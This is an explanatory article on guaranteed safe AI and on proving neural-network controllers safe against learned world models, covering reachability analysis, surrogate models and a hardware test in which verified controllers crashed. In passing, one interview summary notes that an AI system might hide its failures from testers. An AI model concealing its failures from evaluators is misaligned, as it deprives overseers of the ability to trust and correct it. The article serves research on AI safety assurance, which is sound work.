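# What verifying controllers against neural models teaches about guaranteed safe AI

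## What does guaranteed safe AI propose, and what does it share with control verification?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI safe by mathematical proof. A developer specifies which outcomes are acceptable and builds a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world. The developer then proves that, in the model, the system causes only acceptable outcomes, or that the probability of an unacceptable one is at most some small stated value. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, introduced the name in May 2024.

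Control engineers already do something like this on a smaller scale when they prove that a controller, the device or program that steers a machine, will keep a car on the road or an aircraft on the runway. In some of this work, the model used in the proof is partly or wholly a neural network trained on data, where an engineer would once have written equations. Control engineers can also run the controller on the real machine and check whether it behaves as predicted, which the makers of a general AI system mostly cannot do. How much their experience teaches about guaranteed safe AI depends on how similar the two kinds of proof are.

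### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, describes how evaluators usually put a finite set of questions to a model, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. Evaluators learn of a problem if an unsafe answer turns up, but they learn rather little if none does, because users will try other prompts and build software that calls the model repeatedly in untested ways. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions, which a finite sample can't supply without further assumptions.

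Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, gives two more reasons in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. An AI system might hide its failures from the people testing it. A powerful system, once released, may also change the world so much that the test conditions no longer resemble the conditions of use.

The framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

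Guaranteed safe AI needs a world model because physical safety can't be specified in terms of an AI system's inputs and outputs alone. Some other properties can, such as the requirement that a tiny change to an image must not change the label the system gives it. For physical safety, Dalrymple offers as a sample specification an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have come to no harm had the controller done nothing. Stating that limit requires a model of the surroundings that includes variables for people and injuries and a way to compute what would have happened otherwise.

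In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann distinguishes this world model from the AI system that people use it to judge. People can inspect the world model separately, and the framework doesn't depend on whether a language model has a picture of the world in its weights.

Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is very hard, so a developer can let an untrusted AI search for the proof and rely only on a small checker, simple enough for people to verify. Dalrymple reasonably emphasizes this advantage of the verifier. But the checker doesn't test whether the world model is accurate, so it will accept a valid proof based on a wrong model.

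The third criterion in the position paper's formal definition (Definition 3.1) is relevant to this weakness. Under this criterion, the world model should cover all relevant effects of the AI system and over-approximate them where feasible. An over-approximation is a set that certainly contains every behaviour in question and may contain others that never occur.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second, and in its model the brakes decelerate it at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 10 metres to stop. An automatic brake that triggers 12 metres from a wall is provably safe in this model. But on a wet road the brakes manage only 4, so the car needs 12.5 metres and hits the wall. If the engineer had let the model allow any deceleration from 4 to 6, the verifier would have rejected the 12-metre trigger and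 accepted one at 13. The proof is still valid on days when most of that range never occurs. However, extending the range to lower decelerations requires earlier braking: if the engineer extends it down to 1, the car must start braking 50 metres from the wall.

The engineer in this example put no probabilities on the values between 4 and 6. Decision theorists call such uncertainty Knightian, whereas Bayesian uncertainty assigns every possibility a probability. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can represent both. The verifier can average over the Bayesian uncertainty but has to find the worst case over the Knightian uncertainty.

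The criterion leaves open which effects count as relevant. For a brake, engineers have a long, tested list that includes rain, worn pads and heavy loads. Nobody has such a list for an AI system that writes software or advises a government, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could draw one up. The phrase "where feasible" also allows world models that over-approximate only some of what matters, and a guarantee from such a model is weaker than the name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests.

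### Six levels of world model

The position paper grades world models from 0 to 5, roughly by how much assurance each kind would give if it could be built.

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit world model. Assumptions about the system's effects sit unstated in its training data and design.
- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained black-box simulator, which predicts what happens next but whose workings nobody can read.
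- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which set out what influences what and with what probabilities. People can test the generator by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written.
- **Level 3:** The world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that human experts in the field have audited in full.
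- **Level 4:** The world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- **Level 5:** The guarantee depends on no particular world model, because it holds in every possible world. For a brake this is hopeless, since there are possible worlds without friction.

A neural network trained to imitate a car or an aircraft belongs at level 1. (Some models used in control combine ordinary physics for the motion with a network for the camera only, and these don't fit the scale neatly.) Dalrymple's targets for the British programme were levels 2 to 4, which excluded trained simulators. The reason given in the thesis is that a world model has to serve as "ground truth" about what might happen in deployment, so teams of people must audit it, and they can only audit what they can understand.

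Experience with neural models still seems relevant to guaranteed safe AI, because a level 3 model is also an incomplete description that somebody has to trust. The experts who audit it can forget the wet road, just as a training set can lack it. The levels differ in how people might discover the omission.

The paper also grades verifiers, and some methods that count as guaranteed safe AI don't provide a proof even within the model. At level 9, the highest that Dalrymple counts as guaranteed safe AI, a verifier computes a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation and attaches a proof certificate. Level 8 methods estimate probabilities and bound the error after a finite amount of computation. Level 7 methods combine coherent probabilistic reasoning with an adversarial search for the worst case. After the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme to admit estimates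 that are correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided they include adversarial training.

### Controllers, plants and neural surrogates

In engineering, control means managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through feedback. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines the word this way, then uses it for monitoring AI systems after release.

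The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. The controller is the device or program that reads the plant's sensors and issues commands, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. The commands change the plant's state, the sensors pick up the change, and the controller responds, so the two form a closed loop. Safety is a property of the whole loop, because a braking policy that is safe in one car may be unsafe in a heavier one.

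In symbols, let *x* be the state of the plant, say the car's distance from the wall and its speed, and let *π* be the policy. If the policy can read the state directly, one step of the closed loop is

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *π*(*x*(*t*))),

where *f* is whatever the plant really does. Nobody has *f*. Engineers have a model of it, and when they learn that model from data and let it stand in for the plant during verification, it is a surrogate. A surrogate can also replace a sensor. If the controller steers by camera, the verifier needs to know what the camera would show from each position. No equation gives that, but a neural network can learn to produce the picture. Either way the surrogate is a narrow world model, one that covers a single machine and its immediate surroundings.

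To prove safety, engineers commonly work with the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from given starting states. They begin with the set of starting states, use the model to compute which states can follow in one step, and repeat this from each new set, checking each time that it contains no crash states. Computing these sets exactly is usually infeasible for neural networks, so the verifier computes an over-approximation, a larger set that includes every state in the true one. If the larger set contains no crash states, then neither does the true set.

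There are therefore two over-approximations, which are easy to confuse. The verifier over-approximates what the model can do, and we can prove mathematically that it does. The model is also supposed to over-approximate what the car can do, but we can't establish this by computing on the model.

### The proof and the premise about reality

Both kinds of guarantee have the same logical form. Take some controller or AI system, and consider three sets of behaviours: those that really occur when it runs, those that the model allows, and those that the specification accepts. The verifier proves that everything the model allows is acceptable. A separate premise is that everything that really occurs is something the model allows. From the two together it follows that everything that really occurs is acceptable:

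real behaviours ⊆ behaviours the model allows ⊆ acceptable behaviours.

The left-hand inclusion is the simplest case of what engineers call conformance, a relation between a model and the real system that lets a property proved of the model carry over to the system. In practice the premise is often a model error bound, which states how far the model's predictions can be from reality and under what conditions that limit holds.

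Showing that a controller is safe requires both a proof and a faithful model. In the wet-road example, the proof was correct, but the car still hit the wall. Without a proof, even a perfectly faithful model of the car doesn't establish whether the controller is safe.

The premise matters just as much when the guarantee is a probability. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of harm in the model is at most *p*, and that reality follows the model until some departure, which has a chance of at most *δ*. Harm without a departure has probability at most *p*, and harm after one has probability at most *δ*, so the total chance of harm is at most *p* + *δ*. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the position paper, told The Cognitive Revolution about estimates such as a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system working on power infrastructure breaks its specification. If *p* is one in a million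 and *δ* is one in a hundred, the bound for the real power grid is a little over one in a hundred. Lowering *p* further would reduce that bound by at most one in a million.

The framework's proponents acknowledge these limits. Their description of the verifier includes the qualification "relative to the world model". In the same interview, Ammann compared the hoped-for guarantees to those of civil engineers, who can quantify the chance that a bridge will collapse within ten years, provided nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. The weight limit is an assumption about the world, and drivers can violate it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people should direct their auditing there.

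Ammann and Dalrymple also plan for the premise to fail. Both versions of the thesis include run-time monitoring, in which software compares incoming observations with the world model and flags a mismatch. Dalrymple adds a backup policy that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup performs worse but has stronger guarantees over a wider variety of situations. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as a single system. Control engineers would find this design familiar. It helps only if a mismatch is detected early enough for the backup to act.

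Control engineers can also use hardware replay, in which they run the verified controller on the real system and compare the outcome with what they proved. If the proof was sound but the car hits the wall, they know that either the model failed to allow for something the car did or the program on the car differed from the verified controller. Dalrymple's thesis has a stretch goal that addresses the second possibility, a compiler that gives high assurance that the deployed neural network computes the verified function. Engineers learn less from a safe run, because it shows only that one behaviour was acceptable, while the premise is about all behaviours.

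### Who pursues the idea now

The largest effort described in these terms is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. Dalrymple designed the programme and is now its technical advisor, and Ammann directs it. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The theory work closely resembles control verification. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificates the agency wants as checkable arguments that a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification, which is essentially closed-loop verification. ARIA also wants languages in which people can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains. This turns the conformance premise into a research goal.

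The original plan had three technical areas, for modelling tools, machine learning and applications. The applications were to be physical or operational systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dalrymple set criteria that favoured applications where a world model was most likely to be right. Scientists should already have a solid informal understanding of the field, sufficiently detailed measurements should be available, and small differences in the starting conditions should not make the prediction unreliable.

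Since then ARIA has changed course twice. It first cancelled the machine-learning area just before applications closed and moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). General AI models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon acquire by default many of the abilities that a dedicated team would have been funded to develop. The cancelled area had included the goal of building world models at levels 2 to 4. Later, according to ARIA's programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned the applications area mainly toward cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continue until their scheduled end.

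The remaining two areas are tooling and applications. Tooling covers theory, software infrastructure, ways for people and AI to work together on proofs, and the social questions of who sets specifications and who can rely on a certificate. Applications work starts with cybersecurity, and Ammann still aims to cover physical systems such as energy and transport later. Ammann also reports that international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", a hope expressed in the first thesis, has become less likely.

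The turn to software matters for the comparison with control because it postpones the demonstrations that would have tested the analogy most directly. Software is in some ways the easier case. People designed the processor and the programming language and wrote down how they should behave, so the premise about reality can be based on written specifications. Verified software has also been tested on real machines. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Those proofs concerned code, however, and did not require a model of how a helicopter flies.

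Outside ARIA, the idea has a recognised but modest place. Song and colleagues drew up a set of research priorities based on a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which had more than a hundred participants from eleven countries. Under "guaranteed safety by design", they list world models with formal guarantees, alongside synthesising verified programs and building systems from smaller verified parts. These world models range from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, roughly the same range that Dalrymple had chosen, and Song and colleagues call them hard to construct. They write that formal verification gives a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", but judge that the methods of 2025 could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. They also note that a guarantee may cover only some modules of a system, which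 would still reduce how much people have to control by hand.

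## How is a controller proved safe against a neural model of its surroundings?

A neural network can model either the plant or the camera that the controller uses to steer, and each use makes verification difficult in different ways.

### A network in place of the plant

A neural network dynamic model takes the current state of the system being controlled and a command, and predicts the next state. In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu (2021) trained small networks of this kind to predict how a simple vehicle moves. At each step, their controller picks the command that keeps the vehicle closest to a planned path, out of those the network predicts will lead to a safe state.

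The program can find that command exactly, because the networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A solver can treat each unit as a switch with two positions and search the combinations. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of units, but in practice the solver needed about 0.36 seconds for 100 units and 0.8 seconds for 200.

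A vehicle can be well clear of an obstacle but moving too fast to stop, so checking that its next state is safe isn't enough. Wei and Liu replaced the plain distance rule with one that also accounts for the speed of approach, and tuned it until some safe command always existed. In 100 random collision-avoidance tasks, the distance rule failed every time and the tuned rule succeeded every time. However, they ran these tasks on the neural network itself, "to avoid model mismatch", and they concede that the commands "may be unsafe for the actual dynamics". The results confirm that the method works as intended inside the model, but they are no evidence of how closely the network resembles the vehicle.

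Real plants are also noisy. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, add random noise to the network's prediction and divide the state space into cells. For each cell and each command, they compute the lowest and highest probability of landing in every other cell. Their program then chooses commands assuming that an adversary always picks the worst probabilities within those ranges. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success from each starting cell.

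For a model car that had to pass an obstacle, this took about 36 minutes and 10,000 cells. The program split cells only where the bounds were still far apart, so it needed about a fifth as many cells as a uniformly fine grid would. The bounds hold for the network plus bell-curve noise of a fixed size. If the real car's disturbances are occasionally much larger than this noise, its chance of success may lie outside the bounds.

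It is also possible to bound the probability without following the system through time. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, look for a barrier function *B*, which assigns every state a number that is never negative. It must be at most *η* in the starting states and at least 1 in the unsafe states. From any safe state, its expected value may rise by at most *β* in one step. If such a function exists, then

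probability of staying safe for *N* steps ≥ 1 − (*η* + *βN*).

The rough argument is that the average of *B* is at most *η* + *βN* at step *N*, and a nonnegative quantity with a small average can only rarely reach 1. For instance, if *η* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.001, the system stays safe for 50 steps with probability at least 0.94.

For a simulated cart that balances a pole, Mazouz and colleagues proved a safety probability of at least 0.375 when they divided the state space into 960 regions. With 3,840 regions, the proven bound rose to 0.599, but the computing time went from 18 minutes to nearly four hours. The cart model and controller were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from a tighter calculation. A low bound from such a method is therefore weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

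Researchers have since used reachability analysis when training the networks. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a tool that trains networks this way and then plans with them, including for a pushing task on a real robot.

### A network in place of the camera

When a controller relies on a camera, it is hard even to state what needs proving. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a controller to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. Nobody can define that set of images mathematically, because it depends on the weather, the look of the car and whatever else is on the road. But we can define the set of images that a particular network can generate, and prove something about those instead.

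Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a neural model of the surroundings to verify a controller that steers an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing supplies a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The controller's network uses the image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

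To replace the camera, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. In a GAN, one network generates pictures while a second is trained to distinguish them from the training pictures. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables, extra numbers meant to account for differences between pictures taken from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator's output feeds into the controller's input. Because the combined network computes a steering command from only four numbers, it is small enough for existing verifiers.

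The analysis divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the reachable set for an aircraft that starts anywhere across the runway with its heading off by less than 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set shrank to a small region near the centre line and stayed there.

This result depends on the range of the latent variables. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with values from −1 to 1, but it often produced flawed pictures near the ends, so they verified only the values from −0.8 to 0.8. The cut did little harm to their measure of likeness and was probably sensible. But they were choosing which pictures the proof would cover, and nothing about runways or cameras required that choice.

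*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues against using such latent variables. Because the variables have no physical meaning, engineers have to choose wide ranges for them, and the verifier must then consider many pictures that the camera would never take. Geng and colleagues instead use a surrogate that produces exactly one picture for each state, and they train it to reproduce the controller's reaction to a picture, giving less weight to background that the controller ignores. On a simulated braking task and three standard control problems, their bounds on the margin of safety were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

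The narrower bounds come with a weaker guarantee, because the surrogate doesn't over-approximate the real camera. A real camera takes many different pictures from the same spot as the light changes, while the surrogate has only one picture per state. The proof carries over to the real camera only if the controller reacts to all those pictures in nearly the same way, or if there is enough margin to absorb the difference.

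### The reachability procedure, with a worked example

With either kind of surrogate, the basic calculation goes as follows:

1. Take a box of possible states, such as distances from 3 to 4 metres.
2. If the controller uses a camera, bound every pixel that the surrogate can produce from any state in the box, with any permitted latent values.
3. Bound the commands that the controller can give in response.
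4. Bound the states that can follow, using the plant's equations or the network that replaces them.
5. Check whether the new box touches the unsafe set. If it doesn't, start again from the new box.

The cell is safe in the model if the boxes stay clear of the unsafe set until the car has stopped or the time limit has passed. If a box touches the unsafe set, the result is usually inconclusive, because the box may contain states the model never enters.

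Suppose a car is *x* metres from a wall, and at each step the controller moves it forward by *u* = 0.5 max(0, *x* − 1), half the distance to a mark one metre short of the wall. This formula is a neural network with a single ReLU unit. The learned plant is *x*′ = *x* − *u*, and the car starts between 3 and 4 metres from the wall.

The commands then lie between 1 and 1.5. The simplest way to bound the next distance is interval arithmetic. The verifier subtracts the largest command from the smallest distance and the smallest command from the largest distance, which gives [1.5, 3]. The exact answer is [2, 2.5], since substituting the formula for *u* gives *x*′ = 0.5*x* + 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it, for example, combines the command for a car at 4 metres with a car at 3 metres, which never happens. The excess grows with each step. The second box is [0.5, 2.75], and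 the third is [−0.375, 2.75], which includes the wall, so after three steps the verifier can no longer prove that the controller is safe, even though it is.

One remedy is to keep track of how the command depends on the distance. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verifier does this. It works backward through the network from output to input, bounding each quantity above and below by straight-line functions of the original inputs. In our example, the ReLU unit's input is positive for every distance from 3 to 4, so the bounds are exact and the verifier obtains [2, 2.5]. When a unit's input could fall on either side of zero, the verifier has to enclose the bend in the ReLU function between two lines. The gap between those lines makes the bounds looser, and this looseness adds up over a large network.

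The other remedy is to split the interval. If we cut [3, 4] in half, even interval arithmetic gives [1.75, 2.5] for the nearer half and [2, 2.75] for the farther one, which together cover [1.75, 2.75]. Cutting it into quarters gives [1.875, 2.625]. Each halving removes half of the remaining excess. Li and colleagues describe splitting only the pieces that are still undecided and processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

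Splitting takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables, so it matters where the cuts go. According to Geng and colleagues, a cell can be undecided for two reasons. Some cells contain both safe and unsafe starting states, and no calculation can settle them until a cut separates the two. In other cells every start has the same outcome but the bounds are too wide to show it, and there they cut along the variable that most changes the controller's actions. For a cart-pole system with four state variables, this left an undecided share of 8.18%, compared with 21.88% when they halved every variable in the same computing time.

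Error also builds up from one step to the next, as Cai and colleagues found with an emergency-braking system. A camera watches a stationary vehicle ahead, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. After each step, their verifier rounded the reachable set outward to whole grid cells. A slow car moves very little in a twentieth of a second, but rounding always added the next cell toward the obstacle, so after enough steps the set reached a collision. At first they couldn't prove any cell safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary.

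Treating several control steps as one larger network improved the results because it meant rounding less often. With two steps, 384 of the 10,000 cells were proved safe, and with three steps, 2,669 were. But 38.7% were still undecided. Slowing the controller to 10 commands a second made simulated crashes slightly more common, as one would expect, but it also made the controller much easier to verify, and the undecided share fell to 7.4%.

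In the wall example, suppose the verifier succeeds using the linear bounds. In the model, the car covers half the distance to the one-metre mark at each step, so it never gets closer than 1 metre to the wall. Suppose the real car also rolls forward 0.3 metres per step, perhaps because the road slopes and the training data came from level ground. If it starts 3 metres from the wall, it is 1.7 metres away after one step, then 1.05, 0.725, 0.425 and 0.125 metres away after the next four, and it hits the wall on the sixth.

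As on the wet road, the proof is valid but the model is wrong. Inside the one-metre mark, the controller commands no movement. This is safe in the model, where a car without a command stands still, but the real car doesn't. Better bounds or finer splitting wouldn't have helped, because they only bring the verifier's result closer to the model's exact behaviour, which is safe.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

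In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett took up the braking problem that Cai and colleagues had left unfinished. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford, also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

Their surrogate is a compromise between a GAN, whose latent variables have no particular meaning, and a surrogate with no variation at all. Each of its latent variables stands for a physical quantity with a known range. In the colour version of the braking problem, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The verifier lets the sun take any height at every step, although the real sun barely moves in the twentieth of a second between steps. This makes the analysis conservative and the bounds somewhat looser.

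It also makes the surrogate easier to audit, although the surrogate is still a trained black box. People can understand its inputs, so they can see that the proof covers every height of the sun but not rain or fog. They could not learn this from a latent variable that runs from −0.01 to 0.01, as in the earlier GAN.

To train the surrogate, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames from 240 drives in one simulated town in CARLA, a driving simulator. They kept 50 of the drives out of training and used their 2,487 frames to test how faithfully the surrogate reproduced them. Its root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), compared with 0.191 for the earlier colour GAN. It scored 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and the GAN scored 0.489. The surrogate has about 29,000 parameters, compared with the GAN's 3.86 million.

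The comparison may slightly favor the new surrogate, because its training frames came from the same set of drives as the test frames, and Cai and colleagues had not published what they trained the GAN on. A pixel error of 0.118 is also substantial.

Akinwande and colleagues also built a stronger verification procedure. It first simulates thousands of random starts in each cell and marks the whole cell unsafe if any of them crashes. For the remaining cells, it computes reachable sets forward in time, tightening the bounds and splitting where necessary. If that doesn't prove a cell safe, it also works backward from the collision to compute which states could still lead to a crash in the time remaining. The cell is safe if the forward set at some intermediate step contains none of these states.

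They ran the procedure on both the old greyscale GAN and their own colour surrogate. Each run covered 10,000 cells, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

| Surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Earlier (2024) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | New (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
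| Colour, with sun height | New (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Both greyscale rows use the same surrogate, so comparing them isolates the effect of the verifier. All but one of the 3,868 cells that the earlier verifier had left undecided turned out to be safe. Backward analysis settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. The last fifth of the cells took about 880 of the 1,043 GPU-hours.

On the colour version, the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells, either proving them safe or finding a crash in them. Nearly all the remaining cells were still unanalysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that a complete run would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The high number of crashes is only weak evidence against the controller. At full braking the model car slows at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. By that arithmetic, nearly a third of the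 starting states end in a collision whatever the controller does.

The published controller estimates distances from the picture with an attention network, the type used in language models, which is hard to bound tightly. For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a simpler convolutional network. With about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells using the convolutional network and 10 using an attention network of the published size. But the attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one. An engineer who needs a proof may therefore have reason to use the less accurate network in a car.

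### What these studies prove and what they measure

When Akinwande and colleagues mark a cell as safe, their calculation has covered every starting state in the cell and every permitted sequence of latent values, which no amount of simulation could do. Their one reservation about the calculation is that they don't claim to have ruled out rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds. The world model in this proof consists of the surrogate and the equations of motion.

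Nobody has proved that such a world model covers all relevant effects, as guaranteed safe AI requires. The only evidence is statistics on a finite set of pictures. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest one their generator could produce. The measure helped compare generators and exposed one that apparently drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, but all the pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Akinwande and colleagues report pixel errors averaged over the test frames. Such an average can be low even if the controller badly misjudges the distance in a few frames, which may be enough to cause a crash if they come at the wrong moment.

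The researchers acknowledge that proving a controller safe against a neural model does not prove it safe in the real world. Katz and colleagues call their guarantees "only as strong as the expressiveness of the generative model". Cai and colleagues write that "safety of the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world" (a cGAN is a GAN that generates pictures for a given state). Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

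The braking study used no physical camera. Its training and test frames both came from the CARLA simulator, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the surrogate matched CARLA. It would have left open whether CARLA matches a real road, and Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step.

The surrogate also replaces only the camera. The proof models the car's motion with ordinary equations that use two fixed constants for deceleration, and it sets the allowance for disturbances to zero. It therefore doesn't cover a wet road, however accurate the surrogate's images are.

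## What happened when verified controllers ran on real machines?

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, report a detailed hardware test of verified neural controllers from 2019 and 2020. They proved that neural networks could steer a small racing car safely through a hand-written model of a corridor. They then ran the same networks in a real corridor, where some of them crashed every time.

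### The car, the model and the property

The car is a tenth of normal size and comes from a racing competition called F1/10. It drove around a square of corridors, turning right at each corner. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 1,081 rays. The controllers used 21 of those rays. Ten times a second, a neural network turned the distances into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle stayed fixed, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

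For the car's motion, Ivanov and colleagues used standard equations for a vehicle with front steering. If *v* is the speed, *θ* the heading, *δ* the steering angle and *L* the distance between the axles, then

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*, d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*, d*θ*/d*t* = (*v*/*L*) tan *δ*.

They left out sideways slip because most verification tools couldn't handle the function it requires, and they saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds.

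The LiDAR model is simple geometry, but it is hard to verify. If a wall is *d* metres away and a ray leaves at an angle *φ* from the perpendicular, the ray travels *d*/cos *φ* metres before it hits. With a wall 1 metre away, a ray at 75 degrees travels 3.86 metres and a ray at 77 degrees travels 4.45, so a small uncertainty in the heading can cause a large uncertainty in the distance. Near a corner, the verifier may also be unable to determine which wall a ray hits, in which case it has to follow every possibility. The neural network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time. One controller with 41 rays was near the limit of what the verifier could handle, and the verifier finished neither of the two controllers with 61.

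Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve 21-ray controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and learns from a reward. They trained six with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a more stable successor. The reward penalized sharp steering, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

The verifier tried to prove that the car would never come within 0.3 metres of a wall. The proof had to cover seven seconds, long enough to take the first turn, and any start in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor. The verifier cut this strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and treated each one separately. Where the bounds were too loose, it tried slices of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. It proved the property for seven controllers with the widest slices and for three more with slices of 0.2 centimetres. For the last two, it had no proof after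 ten hours on the narrowest slices.

### Ten runs each in two corridors

The real corridor had the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the corridor unaltered.

| Training | Neurons per layer | No. | Slice width in proof | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 9/10 | 0/10 |
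| DDPG | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 3 | no proof | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | 0.2 cm | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | no proof | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 5/10 |
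| TD3 | 128 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |

The twelve controllers were safe in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered and in 72 of 120 with them uncovered. The ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 and 64 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20 and 8 of 20. If the model had included everything that happened, the verified controllers would not have crashed. The scoring was more lenient than the specification, because a run counted as safe if the car hit no wall. A car that passed 10 centimetres from the wall violated the specification but still scored as safe.

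The preprint, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), *Case Study*, gave somewhat different figures. Its seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 covered runs and 47 of 70 uncovered ones, and its five unverified controllers were safe in 45 of 50 and 29 of 50. By publication, Ivanov and colleagues had proofs for three more controllers, and one TD3 controller's uncovered score had fallen from nine to five, which lowered the overall uncovered total from 76 to 72. Because there were so few controllers, these changes widened the verified group's lead in the uncovered corridor from 9 percentage points in the preprint to 24 in the published version.

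Reflections caused the crashes. A laser beam that hits a shiny surface can bounce away without returning to the scanner, so the scan shows a gap where there is a wall. In the LiDAR model, every ray returns the correct distance, so these gaps never occur. Covering the shiny surfaces removed most of the faults, but reflections also caused at least some of the remaining crashes.

Ivanov and colleagues had checked the LiDAR model beforehand with the car standing still in a known position. More than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. But the check excluded reflected rays, so it did not test the model on the readings that caused the crashes.

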